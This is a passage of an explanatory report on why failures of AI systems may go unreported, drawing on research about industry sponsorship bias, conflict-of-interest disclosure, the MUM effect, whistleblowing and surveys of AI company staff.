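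Changes over time help to separate the effect of payments from the companies' choice of whom to pay. *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* compared doctors who had received payments for this kind of insulin in 2016 with similar doctors who had not, 102,590 in total. In 2017 the paid doctors' prescriptions led to an average of 57.8 more insurance claims per doctor. But the gap had grown by only 2.4 claims since 2016, so about 96% of it already existed in the year of the payments. Earlier payments or the companies' choice of doctors might have caused part of that existing gap. Someone who looked only at 2017 could overestimate the effect of a year's payments by a factor of more than 20.

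Even if gifts do influence doctors, gratitude may not be the cause, because a doctor also hears a sales pitch over lunch. The review *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically* describes doctors who prescribed about three times as much of two drugs after an all-expenses-paid trip to a company symposium, and who insisted that the trip had not influenced them. The same review found no significant association between free lunches and requests for hospitals to stock the company's drug. Similarly, a sponsored AI researcher might praise a model out of gratitude, because they know the product better, or because they already held the opinion that attracted the sponsor.

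### Why people avoid giving bad news

People are reluctant to give bad news even to someone they owe nothing. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect in 1970, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to exclude any earlier relationship and any obvious reward or punishment for the messenger. Each participant took a telephone message asking a stranger to call home about either good or bad news. Participants were more willing to tell the stranger what kind of news it was when it was good.

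In an experiment with 309 people for *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, participants were just as reluctant to give bad news when the recipient contacted them by email or text message as when the two met face to face, so the reluctance did not seem to depend on being present when the recipient got upset. The pattern fitted a private fear of distressing the other person better than a concern with making a good impression. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities and counted how many came back. When the message was important, people in every city except Madrid returned more postcards with good news than with bad. There was no such difference for unimportant messages.

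Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, studied whether people would tell their managers about a serious problem with a software project. They were more willing if an outside vendor was at fault, provided that the vendor could not hide the problem entirely. By this logic, an engineer at a hospital that has bought a faulty chatbot should find it easier to tell the hospital than an engineer at the AI company would find it to tell their own boss, because the hospital's engineer can blame the AI company. Park and colleagues also suggest that managers should stress how little time remains to fix defects before delivery.

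In *Reporting bad news on software projects*, Keil, Im and Mähring had people in the United States and South Korea play an employee on a troubled project. A chance to shift the blame made the Americans more willing to report but had no significant effect on the Koreans. *Will they report it?*, which used part of a test developed by Keil, found no significant difference between graduate students from different regions, or between those with and without work experience. Neither result is a sound basis for assuming that AI laboratories in one country will be more candid than those in another.

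### Loyalty, and what people say they would do

An insider's colleagues are often friends, so reporting a failure can feel like a betrayal. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) reports five studies of this conflict. People who valued fairness more relative to loyalty said they would be more willing to report wrongdoing, and so did people who had just written about the importance of fairness instead of loyalty. In another of the studies, 74 people described a time they had reported unethical behaviour and 61 described a time they had kept quiet. Those who had reported it used ten times as many words about fairness and justice, while those who had kept quiet used twice as many about loyalty.

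People may cite loyalty afterwards because it sounds more respectable than fear. Reviews of earlier research had found no consistent association between people's moral values and their decisions to report. Waytz and colleagues say that five minutes of writing will not turn government contractors into leakers. They suggest that organisations emphasise fairness in their codes of ethics and describe reporting as loyalty to the greater good.

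That suggestion fits the argument of other psychologists, van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025), that reporting also involves conflicting loyalties. An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw may feel loyal to the team that built the model, but also to the profession and the public. The psychologists found that people's decisions about reporting depended on how abstractly they thought about the situation, and recommend reminding employees of the larger groups they belong to.

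A group can benefit from members who are willing to report wrongdoing and still treat them badly. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) reviewed experiments in which a chance to report wrongdoing made groups more cooperative, and others in which people who had behaved badly denigrated those who spoke out. The careers of real whistleblowers are much better evidence than these experiments of how severe that treatment can be.

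Most of these studies asked people what they would do, and people are poor judges of that. In a 2012 experiment by Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange, a researcher asked 149 students to write to friends and urge them to join a study of sensory deprivation. The researcher said the procedure had badly distressed earlier participants and told the students not to mention this. Students could write the message, refuse, or report the researcher to an ethics committee by putting a form in a nearby box.

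| Response | Students who faced the request (149) | Students who predicted their response (138) |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | 77% | 4% |
| Refused | 14% | 32% |
| Reported the researcher | 9% | 65% |

Students were about seven times as likely to say they would report as to do so in the real situation. The students had no salary or visa at stake and had only just met the researcher. Personality measures didn't distinguish those who reported from those who complied, so a company could not easily solve the problem by hiring braver people. *On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) studied defiance of an unjust authority in six experimental conditions with 600 more students.

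The sevenfold gap is specific to this experiment, in which the students had only a few minutes to decide. An AI researcher can take longer and consult a lawyer. Even so, if a survey finds that 65% of an AI company's staff say they would report a dangerous failure, that figure is not a reliable prediction of how many would do so.

### Bias that people do not notice

The buyers in Munich knew that they were short-changing their clients, but people with a more ambiguous task can favour a sponsor while sincerely believing they are being fair. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, had participants value a company that was up for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one of them. All had the same information, but the auditors' valuations leaned towards their clients' interests.

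To check whether those auditors were only saying what their clients wanted to hear, the experimenters also asked for private judgments and rewarded accuracy. The private judgments were biased in the same direction. Moore and colleagues concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments, which supports the suspicion from the study of audit partners that bias can enter before anyone consciously decides to please a client.

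Self-interest seems to work quickly and automatically, whereas professional duty takes deliberate effort. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the gradual way a conflict of interest compromises professionals, who often don't realise how far it has gone. An auditor who gives a client the benefit of the doubt this year has a reason to do it again next year, because stopping would mean admitting the earlier judgment was wrong.

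This can easily happen in AI evaluation. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 3 of 100 conversations. The evaluator has to decide whether three is a lot, whether the prompts were realistic and whether the finding belongs in the summary or an appendix. A sponsored evaluator could resolve each question in the company's favour without writing a false sentence. Threatening to punish dishonesty would not help much, since the evaluator is not being dishonest. Setting the threshold for a failure before the test would help more, as would having somebody grade the conversations without knowing which company made the model.

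### When declaring interests makes advice worse

Journals usually deal with conflicts of interest by asking authors to declare them. Cain wrote a doctoral dissertation on the shortcomings of this remedy, and in 2005 published the best-known experiment on it with George Loewenstein and Don Moore. Students acting as estimators guessed the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, the advisers, could inspect the jar closely and sent the estimators a suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the estimator's guess was accurate, and others if it was high. In some sessions with advisers who earned more for high guesses, the estimators learned how the adviser was paid.

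| What the adviser earned money for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, interest not declared | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, interest declared | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Declaring the interest led advisers to raise their suggestions by $4.00. The estimators became more sceptical, guessing $6.02 below the suggestion instead of $3.35. But this extra discount of $2.67 was smaller than the $4.00 increase, so their guesses still rose by $1.33. The warned estimators also earned less than those who knew nothing about the advisers' incentives. Advisers may have felt that it was acceptable to mislead an estimator who had been warned, or may have exaggerated because they expected to be discounted.

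Declaring a gift doesn't always backfire. Malmendier and Schmidt ran a version of their experiment in which clients learned whether the producer had given a gift and which product the buyer had chosen. The gift raised the giver's chance of a sale by 22 percentage points, compared with 29 when clients weren't told, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They argue that if a gift creates a real bond, the recipient has no reason to be ashamed of it.

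Requiring people to declare conflicts of interest can do more good before they accept the money. In experiments that Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers who could avoid a conflict often did so if they would otherwise have to declare it. Having to declare a consulting fee from an AI company might persuade a professor to turn it down. The requirement would do little for a researcher who studies a closed model and has to get access from its maker.

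Seeking a second opinion could also help protect readers, although Sah and Loewenstein (2015) found that advisers with a conflict of interest sometimes gave more biased advice when they knew that the other person could consult somebody else. A company's chosen evaluator might likewise write a more biased report if it knew that a government institute would test the model too.

Declaring sponsorship is still useful because it lets other people study the effects of sponsorship. The public funder in Holman and Bruner's simulation could help only if it knew which work industry had paid for. But readers of a single paper should not assume they can correct for a bias just because the paper discloses its possible source.

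### From students to AI researchers

The experiments involve a few dollars and people who met an hour earlier, whereas an AI researcher may depend on a company for years. The evidence does not support assuming that the effects are therefore far larger in AI. In Munich a larger gift had, if anything, less influence, and the effect of gifts faded when the client stood to lose almost everything. A researcher who finds that a chatbot recommends a lethal combination of drugs is unlikely to hide it merely out of gratitude for $1,000 of credit. Gratitude is more likely to affect findings that are bad but not shocking, such as a model performing somewhat worse than its maker claims.

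Long relationships probably strengthen the pressure not to report failures. The best evidence is the Swiss pharmacy experiment, where the gift of toothpaste helped only if the buyer and the representative already knew each other, but those relationships involved only occasional visits of ten to fifteen minutes. A fellow who has worked with a mentor for months has received much more than a small gift and knows exactly who would have to deal with the consequences of a damaging paper. If the MUM effect comes from a fear of distressing the recipient, it should also be stronger for that fellow.

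The student buyers in Munich gained nothing by choosing the better product, whereas a researcher who exposes a serious flaw may gain citations and a reputation for independence. Hiding a result about a public model is also riskier than picking the wrong lottery in private, because others can repeat the test.

The experiments can't show what share of AI failures goes unreported because of gratitude or loyalty. An AI company that has more applicants for computing credits than it can supply could help to find out by choosing recipients at random. If a neutral funder gave the other applicants the same amount of computing, both groups could run the same tests. Any difference in how often they reported failures would measure the effect of the company's gift, including the effect of hoping for another one.

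## Comparisons of sponsored and independent research

Unless they assign sponsorship at random, researchers have to compare published studies by sponsored and independent teams on the same question. They gather all the studies of one class of drug, for example, sort them by who paid, and count how many in each group favour the product. In more careful comparisons, the people judging each study's findings don't know who paid for it. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes hundreds of studies of industry influence in medicine since the mid-1990s, many of which use this method.

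The usual measure is a risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies that favour the product divided by the share of independent studies that do. If 60 of 100 sponsored studies and 50 of 100 independent ones favour a drug, the risk ratio is 1.2.

### Drugs and medical devices

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, collected 75 papers that compared sponsored with independent research and together covered more than 8,000 trials. The confidence intervals in the table are the ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well.

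| What the review compared | Risk ratio, sponsored to independent | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether the product works favour it | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour it | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour it | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Blinding reduces the risk of bias | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

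The second row is the most relevant to AI, because an AI system's failures resemble a drug's harms more than its benefits, but the evidence in that row is also the weakest. It rests on four papers, and within its interval, sponsored studies could be anywhere from about a third less likely to almost three times as likely to report reassuring results on harms. The review is good evidence that sponsored research reports more favorable results on how well products work, but it leaves open whether sponsored research also reports less of the harm they do.

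Lundh and colleagues also checked whether sponsored trials were less well conducted. They found no difference in how the trials assigned patients to treatments, how completely they followed them up, or how selectively they reported outcomes. Sponsored trials did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. They concluded in their Cochrane review that the standard checklists for bias don't capture whatever makes sponsored research more favourable. For example, a well-run trial can still compare a new drug with too low a dose of the old one.

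The pattern is less clear in surgery. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* found 11 earlier studies of the question, five of which reported a link between sponsorship and positive results. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically.

Partial sponsorship may be enough to produce mostly favourable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the 303 trials that industry funded alone and 80% of the 106 that it funded jointly with others. But highly cited trials are an unusual sample, since doctors may cite a trial more often when it finds that a treatment works.

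### Soft drinks and second-hand smoke

*Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk. Two people who knew nothing about the funding graded the articles' conclusions, and a third, who had not seen the conclusions, classified the sponsors. Only 111 of the articles declared any funding. Of these, 24 were funded entirely by industry and 52 had no industry funding.

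*Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007), a commentary on the study, reports that none of the 16 industry-funded experiments reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with seven of the 19 experiments without industry funding. Thus 100% of the industry-funded experiments and 63% of the others avoided an unfavourable conclusion, a risk ratio of about 1.6.

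The best-known figure from this study is much larger. Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.61 times as high with industry funding. But odds ratios exaggerate differences when most studies are favourable anyway. If 95% of sponsored studies and 75% of independent ones favour a product, the odds are 19 to 1 and 3 to 1. The odds ratio is then 6.3, while the risk ratio is 1.27. The figure of 7.61 therefore doesn't show that nutrition research is several times more biased than drug research. Its confidence interval, 1.27 to 45.73, is also too wide to support much more than the direction of the effect.

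Lesser and colleagues adjusted for the year, the type of drink and the authors' own ties to the industry, but they could not adjust for quality because the articles varied too much. They suspected that companies might pay only for studies they expected to like, and noted that every study funded entirely by industry concerned a product in which the sponsor had a stake. To the objection that all scientists are biased in some way, they replied that one scientist may build a career on a theory and another on debunking it. They argued that such biases tend to cancel out over time, whereas a sponsor's money biases research in one direction.

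The effect of sponsorship is easier to isolate in review articles, because their authors can all read the same published studies. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 reviews and found that 39 concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those 39. After controlling for review quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero found that a tobacco tie was the only factor associated with that conclusion.

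When people review the same literature and reach different conclusions, a better product or a missing trial can't easily explain the difference. The tobacco companies may still have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. The companies were also unusually determined sponsors. The European Environment Agency lists suppressing and criticising unwelcome research among their strategies, so AI companies may not have an effect of the same size.

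*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, a similar comparison of reviews about artificially sweetened drinks and weight, found favourable results in three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies and in one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. Four sponsored reviews are too few to show how large the effect of sponsorship is.

### Antidepressant trials that journals never carried

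All these comparisons start from published work, so they can't count unpublished studies. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, avoided this problem by starting from the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA the trials it intends to use in its application, specify beforehand how it will analyse them, and hand over the results. Turner and colleagues took the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for a journal article matching each trial.

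| The FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive against the FDA's view | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%. In the FDA's files, 51% of trials were positive. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were, with an average advantage over placebo of 0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.31. Even with the missing trials included, the drugs worked better than placebo on average.

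Of the 23 trials without a journal article, 22 had not been positive. A doctor who knew that a trial existed but couldn't find it in a journal could therefore have been about 96% sure that its results were negative or ambiguous. Without the FDA's list, though, the doctor would not have known that the trial existed.

The 11 articles that contradicted the FDA each presented a positive result as if it were the main outcome, although the main outcome named in advance had shown no significant benefit. Two of the articles still reported that planned outcome less prominently, and nine left it out.

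Turner and colleagues could not tell whether authors and sponsors had withheld the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. All the trials came from companies' applications, so the study had no independent group for comparison. It therefore measures how much evidence went unpublished, but not how much more would have been published without a sponsor. It covers the drugs' efficacy but not their side effects.

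*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), an update of the earlier work, covers 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) had an article that agreed with the FDA, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the update's slightly different count. Five of the eight exceptions were unpublished trials of a single drug, vilazodone. Registration rules had changed in the meantime, but with so few drugs, one company's practices can greatly change the overall percentage.

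### What researchers have counted in AI

AI researchers have mostly counted ties to companies instead of comparing the findings of sponsored and independent researchers. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, collected 58,687 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They counted a conflict of interest whenever at least one author listed a company as an affiliation. By that definition, 16,226 papers (27.65%) had one, and the share was more than a third in 2024. Company staff wrote 1,574 papers without any academic co-author. Bosten and Kleinberg stress that a conflict of interest doesn't mean anyone acted on it. They also note that the field's main association had no mandatory declaration of interests for its conferences.

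Counts based on affiliations miss professors who have company grants but list only a university address. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (December 2025) looked for company funding in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with such funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, when the data end. The average for 2018 to 2022 was about 10%. For that period, counting affiliations would therefore give a much higher estimate of company involvement in AI research than counting acknowledged funding.

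Company-funded papers, a tenth of the literature, had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with no funding. The study also describes company-funded research as insular, because it cited other company-funded papers 2 percentage points more than the average paper did. But the tendency to cite papers from the same funding group was even stronger among papers with other funding or none, so this is weak evidence of an industry echo chamber.

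The most detailed count of undeclared ties concerns social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them, or written papers with their staff. They counted only ties within the period for which the journal required disclosure, which was three to five years.

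Of the articles, 49% had such a tie, but only 20% showed any sign of one in print. Of the 227 that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. The definition is broad, so an article about Facebook could count if one co-author had written a paper with a Google employee three years earlier. But the search also missed many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with the CVs of academic editors, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

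A researcher who reports a failure may have the paper judged by editors and reviewers who also have ties to companies. About a third of the academic editors had such ties, as did about 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals had published. Ties were less common among authors in general, at 21%, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

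Undeclared ties also turn up in writing on AI policy, though the evidence is a single example, which can't show how common they are. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) discusses a 2024 article which argued that governments should have strong evidence before committing to far-reaching AI rules. Five of the article's 17 authors had company positions that it didn't mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded technology companies. A later note acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't name the companies. A lawmaker might well have read the article differently with that information.

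### Topics that company laboratories leave alone

A company can also keep a failure out of the literature by not studying the area where it would appear. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words indicating risky real-world uses of AI, and found them in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

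Those totals hide differences between topics. The rates below follow from the study's counts, which divide the credit for joint papers between institutions.

| Topic | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Factual and coding errors | 16 | 8 |

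Companies published research on factual and coding errors at twice the rate of universities, even though such errors embarrass them. Customers complain about these errors, so a company gains from understanding them. The companies were much less interested in medical settings and misinformation, where the people harmed may not be the ones who pay for the product.

Some of these rates are based on very few papers, since the companies had only nine on medicine and eight on misinformation. The keywords were also narrow. A paper counted as medical if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so the search could have missed a study of chatbots giving patients dangerous advice about medicines. Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap to commercial incentives and to a tradition in AI safety of concentrating on catastrophic risks from the model itself. Whichever matters more, most of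 the gap probably comes from studies that nobody ran rather than from withheld results.

Social media research has a similar gap. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that ties to companies were unusually common in articles about users who share misinformation and unusually rare in articles about how the platforms work. They could not tell whether the companies had changed what researchers wanted to study or had supported people who already preferred to study users.

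### Other explanations for favourable results

A company may get better results because its product is better, or because it knows which of its products to test. Suppose that half of all new drugs work, and that independent researchers choose which ones to test without knowing which are better. Half of their trials will be favourable. Suppose also that companies run a cheap pilot study first and pay for a full trial only if the drug passes, as 70% of good drugs and 40% of bad ones do. Out of every 100 drugs, 35 good and 20 bad ones go on to a full trial, so 64% of those trials are favourable. Even if everyone publishes every full trial, the companies' trials are 1.27 times as likely to be favourable as the independent ones, which is the same risk ratio that Cochrane found for efficacy results.

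Trials that compare two companies' drugs help to test this explanation. If two companies that make statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, each find their own statin better than the other's, they can't both have the better drug. Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) found that trials comparing a statin with another drug were more likely to favour the sponsor's product. Both companies could still be reporting honestly if each had chosen a dose or an outcome measure that suited its own drug. AI companies have the same freedom when they choose tests to compare their models with competitors'.

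Sponsored studies sometimes reach more favourable conclusions even when their data are not more favourable. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal experiments and found larger benefits in the independent studies. Yet 18 of 19 studies with industry money reached a conclusion in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of 28 without it, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps companies want accurate animal data before they spend heavily on human trials, but care less about how the data are described. For readers of AI evaluations, this is a reason to check the tables before trusting the summary.

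Industrial selection, which Holman and Bruner simulated, is another way for a literature to favour sponsors although nobody withholds a result.

### A comparison that could find withheld AI failures

Counting published AI papers might even lead readers to blame the wrong group for withholding results. An independent researcher who breaks a chatbot's safeguards has a publishable result, but one who tries and fails may have nothing a conference would accept. Suppose a model fails half of all tests, and independent teams publish 90% of the failures they find but only 30% of the clean results. Then 75% of their papers will report a failure. A sponsored team that published everything would report failures in only 50% of its papers and would look evasive by comparison, even though it had reported its results more completely.

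The antidepressant study was so informative because there was a list of trials that existed independently of their results. An AI version would need a list, drawn up before testing began, of every evaluation that a company had paid for or supplied access to. Each entry would give the model version, the planned test and the result that would count as a failure. Somebody other than the company would have to hold the results, and researchers could then check whether each failure had been made public.

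They would also need a similar list of independent evaluations of the same models, which the antidepressant study lacked. Suppose sponsored and independent evaluators both publish 60% of their clean results, but independent evaluators publish 80% of the failures they find and sponsored ones only 50%. A gap of 30 percentage points that appears only for failures would be strong evidence that sponsorship keeps failures from the public. If sponsored evaluators published fewer results of every kind, blanket confidentiality or a lack of time would be a more likely explanation.

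None of these studies of AI and social media research made such a comparison. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest looking at what researchers publish before and after they join a company, and have released data that could help. Bak-Coleman and colleagues leave comparisons of findings within a single topic to future work. Strauss and colleagues counted topics, and *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* examined funding and citations. The research on AI therefore shows how many researchers have industry ties and which subjects get less attention, but not what share of known failures went unreported.

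AI allows a cheaper check that would be impractical for most drugs. As long as a company keeps an old version of its model available, an independent team could rerun the tests from 50 sponsored and 50 independent evaluations without knowing which were which. If the reruns turned up more unreported failures in the sponsored evaluations, the sponsored evaluators must have either missed or omitted them. To find out which, somebody would have to see the evaluators' original results or ask them.

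## Surveys of researchers and staff, and the contracts they sign

Asking researchers what they withheld costs much less than rerunning their tests, and it can uncover findings that never appeared in a journal or register. But researchers who hide a failure to protect their careers may also hide it in a survey, and those with a grievance may be eager to reply. Contracts avoid these biases because they show what a company could forbid, whether or not it ever did.

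### What scientists report about their funders

In 1997 David Blumenthal and colleagues published a survey of life scientists at the 50 American universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health. They wrote to 3,394 people, and 64% replied. About 20% of these had delayed publishing results by more than six months in the previous three years. Some did so to apply for patents or stay ahead of rivals, so fewer than 20% had withheld unwelcome results for that long. The odds of a delay were about a third higher among scientists with industry research ties, and about three times as high among those commercialising their own research. If AI researchers are similar, a professor's own start-up may be a stronger reason for delay than a company's grant.

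In a more recent survey, *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (2021), McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues asked directly about pressure from funders. They identified 208 published trials of programmes that encourage people to eat better, exercise, practise safer sex or avoid tobacco, alcohol and drugs. They asked an author of each trial how far the funder had done each of seven things, such as asking the team to leave out an unfavourable finding or trying to discredit its members. Authors could answer "not at all", "a little" or "substantially", and the researchers counted either of the last two as suppression.

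Researchers from half the trials responded. Of the 98 who answered these questions, 18 (18%) reported at least one of the seven acts. The most common, which 9% reported, was reluctance to publish results that the funder considered unfavourable. McCrabb and colleagues did not find out whether that reluctance kept any results from being published.

Chance alone would make the 18% uncertain by several percentage points in either direction, but the authors who didn't respond create much more uncertainty. McCrabb and colleagues calculated that the true figure would be 9% if none of these nonrespondents had experienced suppression and 59% if all of them had. The researchers believe 18% is too low, partly because they found authors through published papers and so missed any trial that a funder had suppressed completely.

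They compared their result with three earlier surveys.

| Scientists | What they reported | Share | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian public health researchers | A government funder suppressed their research | 21% | 5.5 years |
| Australian ecologists and conservation scientists | Suppression, mainly of internal communication and media comments | 34% in government, 30% in industry, 5% in universities | Not comparable |
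| Canadian federal scientists | Someone asked them to exclude findings from a report | 24% | 5 years |
| Authors of health behaviour trials | The funder did at least one of seven things | 18% | One trial |

The percentages are similar, but the 18% covers a single trial and the 21% covers 5.5 years of work. A funder has far fewer opportunities to interfere in one trial, so the 18% suggests a higher rate of suppression.

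None of the authors with industry funding reported suppression. This is weak evidence about AI companies, because a firm that pays for an exercise programme may have no product at risk. Suppression was most common among trials funded by government agencies that do more than research (28%, compared with 19% for dedicated research agencies), though the difference could easily be due to chance. Such an agency may run the programme being tested, which would give it a stake in the result similar to that of an AI company paying for an evaluation of its own model.

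These surveys covered what funders or employers did, so they would miss a scientist who dropped a finding without being asked to. *The Chilling Effect*, a 2008 paper on American researchers whose federal grants had come under political attack, is better evidence of self-censorship. About half of those surveyed said they now removed controversial words from their grant applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics. Those researchers had seen a public threat to their funding, whereas most AI researchers have only a vague idea of how a company would react.

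### What employees leave unsaid

In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees from a range of industries. Of these, 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers.

James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011) traced some of this silence to rules that nobody had ever stated. Through four studies, beginning with interviews at a large company, they identified five common beliefs:

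- Criticising a practice will offend the person who created it.
- An employee needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in public.
- Speaking up damages a career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly kept quieter, even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for other influences on silence. The second belief, that people need solid data or a solution before they speak up, may be particularly harmful in AI, where engineers often see a failure long before they can explain it. An engineer who has watched a model give dangerous advice three times without knowing why doesn't have solid data or a solution.

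Much of the evidence on AI companies comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to report risks. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies. According to its *AI Companies*, a large share of them did not know about or did not understand their company's internal system for reporting concerns. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. In an anonymous survey, one insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned which employees had taken the training on how to report.

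AIWI doesn't give the number of people it interviewed or the questions it asked, so "a large share" is hard to interpret. It also campaigns for companies to publish their reporting policies, and people who agree to talk to such a group are probably more worried than their colleagues. The interviews are still useful because they describe how employees can be discouraged from reporting. If attending a training course alerts an employee's manager, some employees will avoid learning about the reporting system, and a company that counts attendance may conclude that nobody has concerns.

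Outsiders can't easily check whether AI companies' whistleblowing systems deserve more trust. In November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI had a public policy, xAI and Anthropic said theirs were not public, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, preferred not to answer. OpenAI had published its policy after a dispute over its exit agreements. The institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) recounts that departing staff risked losing equity under those agreements. In January 2026 OpenAI published a revised policy that protects the right to raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policies.

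Even a protective policy may cover only some failures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI's framework 75% for its "speak-up culture" because the framework promises anonymous internal reporting and protection from retaliation. But its protection for employees who go to government agencies covers "imminent threats to public safety", which would not obviously include a medical chatbot that performs somewhat worse than its maker claims. The framework also provides for surveys that ask employees what they expect from future AI. Adding a question about whether they feel able to report a problem would take little effort.

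Some insiders tell investigators about worries they don't air in public. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that found significant concern about safety among workers at leading AI companies. This finding is evidence of how they felt, but it can't establish how many had seen a specific failure and said nothing.

### The survey in which 82% had stayed quiet

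*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half (54%) said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

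The survey came from Movchan Agency, a public relations firm that benefits when journalists repeat a striking number. Three months earlier, Dupré (2026) found in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* that the agency was pitching stories to journalists through invented publicists, some with AI-generated faces. Her article did not concern the survey, which could still have been honest, but nobody should take the agency's figures on trust. To use the 82% as an estimate, a reader would need to know how many people the agency asked, how it found them and how it checked that they worked on AI.

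The question's wording is a problem even if the sample was good. An engineer who once failed to mention that a chatbot got dates wrong has kept quiet about accuracy, so the 82% includes that engineer as well as someone who hid a dangerous flaw. The question also covers only internal meetings, so an employee who said nothing in a meeting but wrote to the head of safety that afternoon would still count as silent.

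A figure of 82% would not be unusual. Milliken and colleagues found 85% among employees in ordinary industries, using a similar "have you ever" question. So the figure is no reason to think that AI workers are more likely to keep quiet than other people, though what they keep quiet about may be more dangerous.

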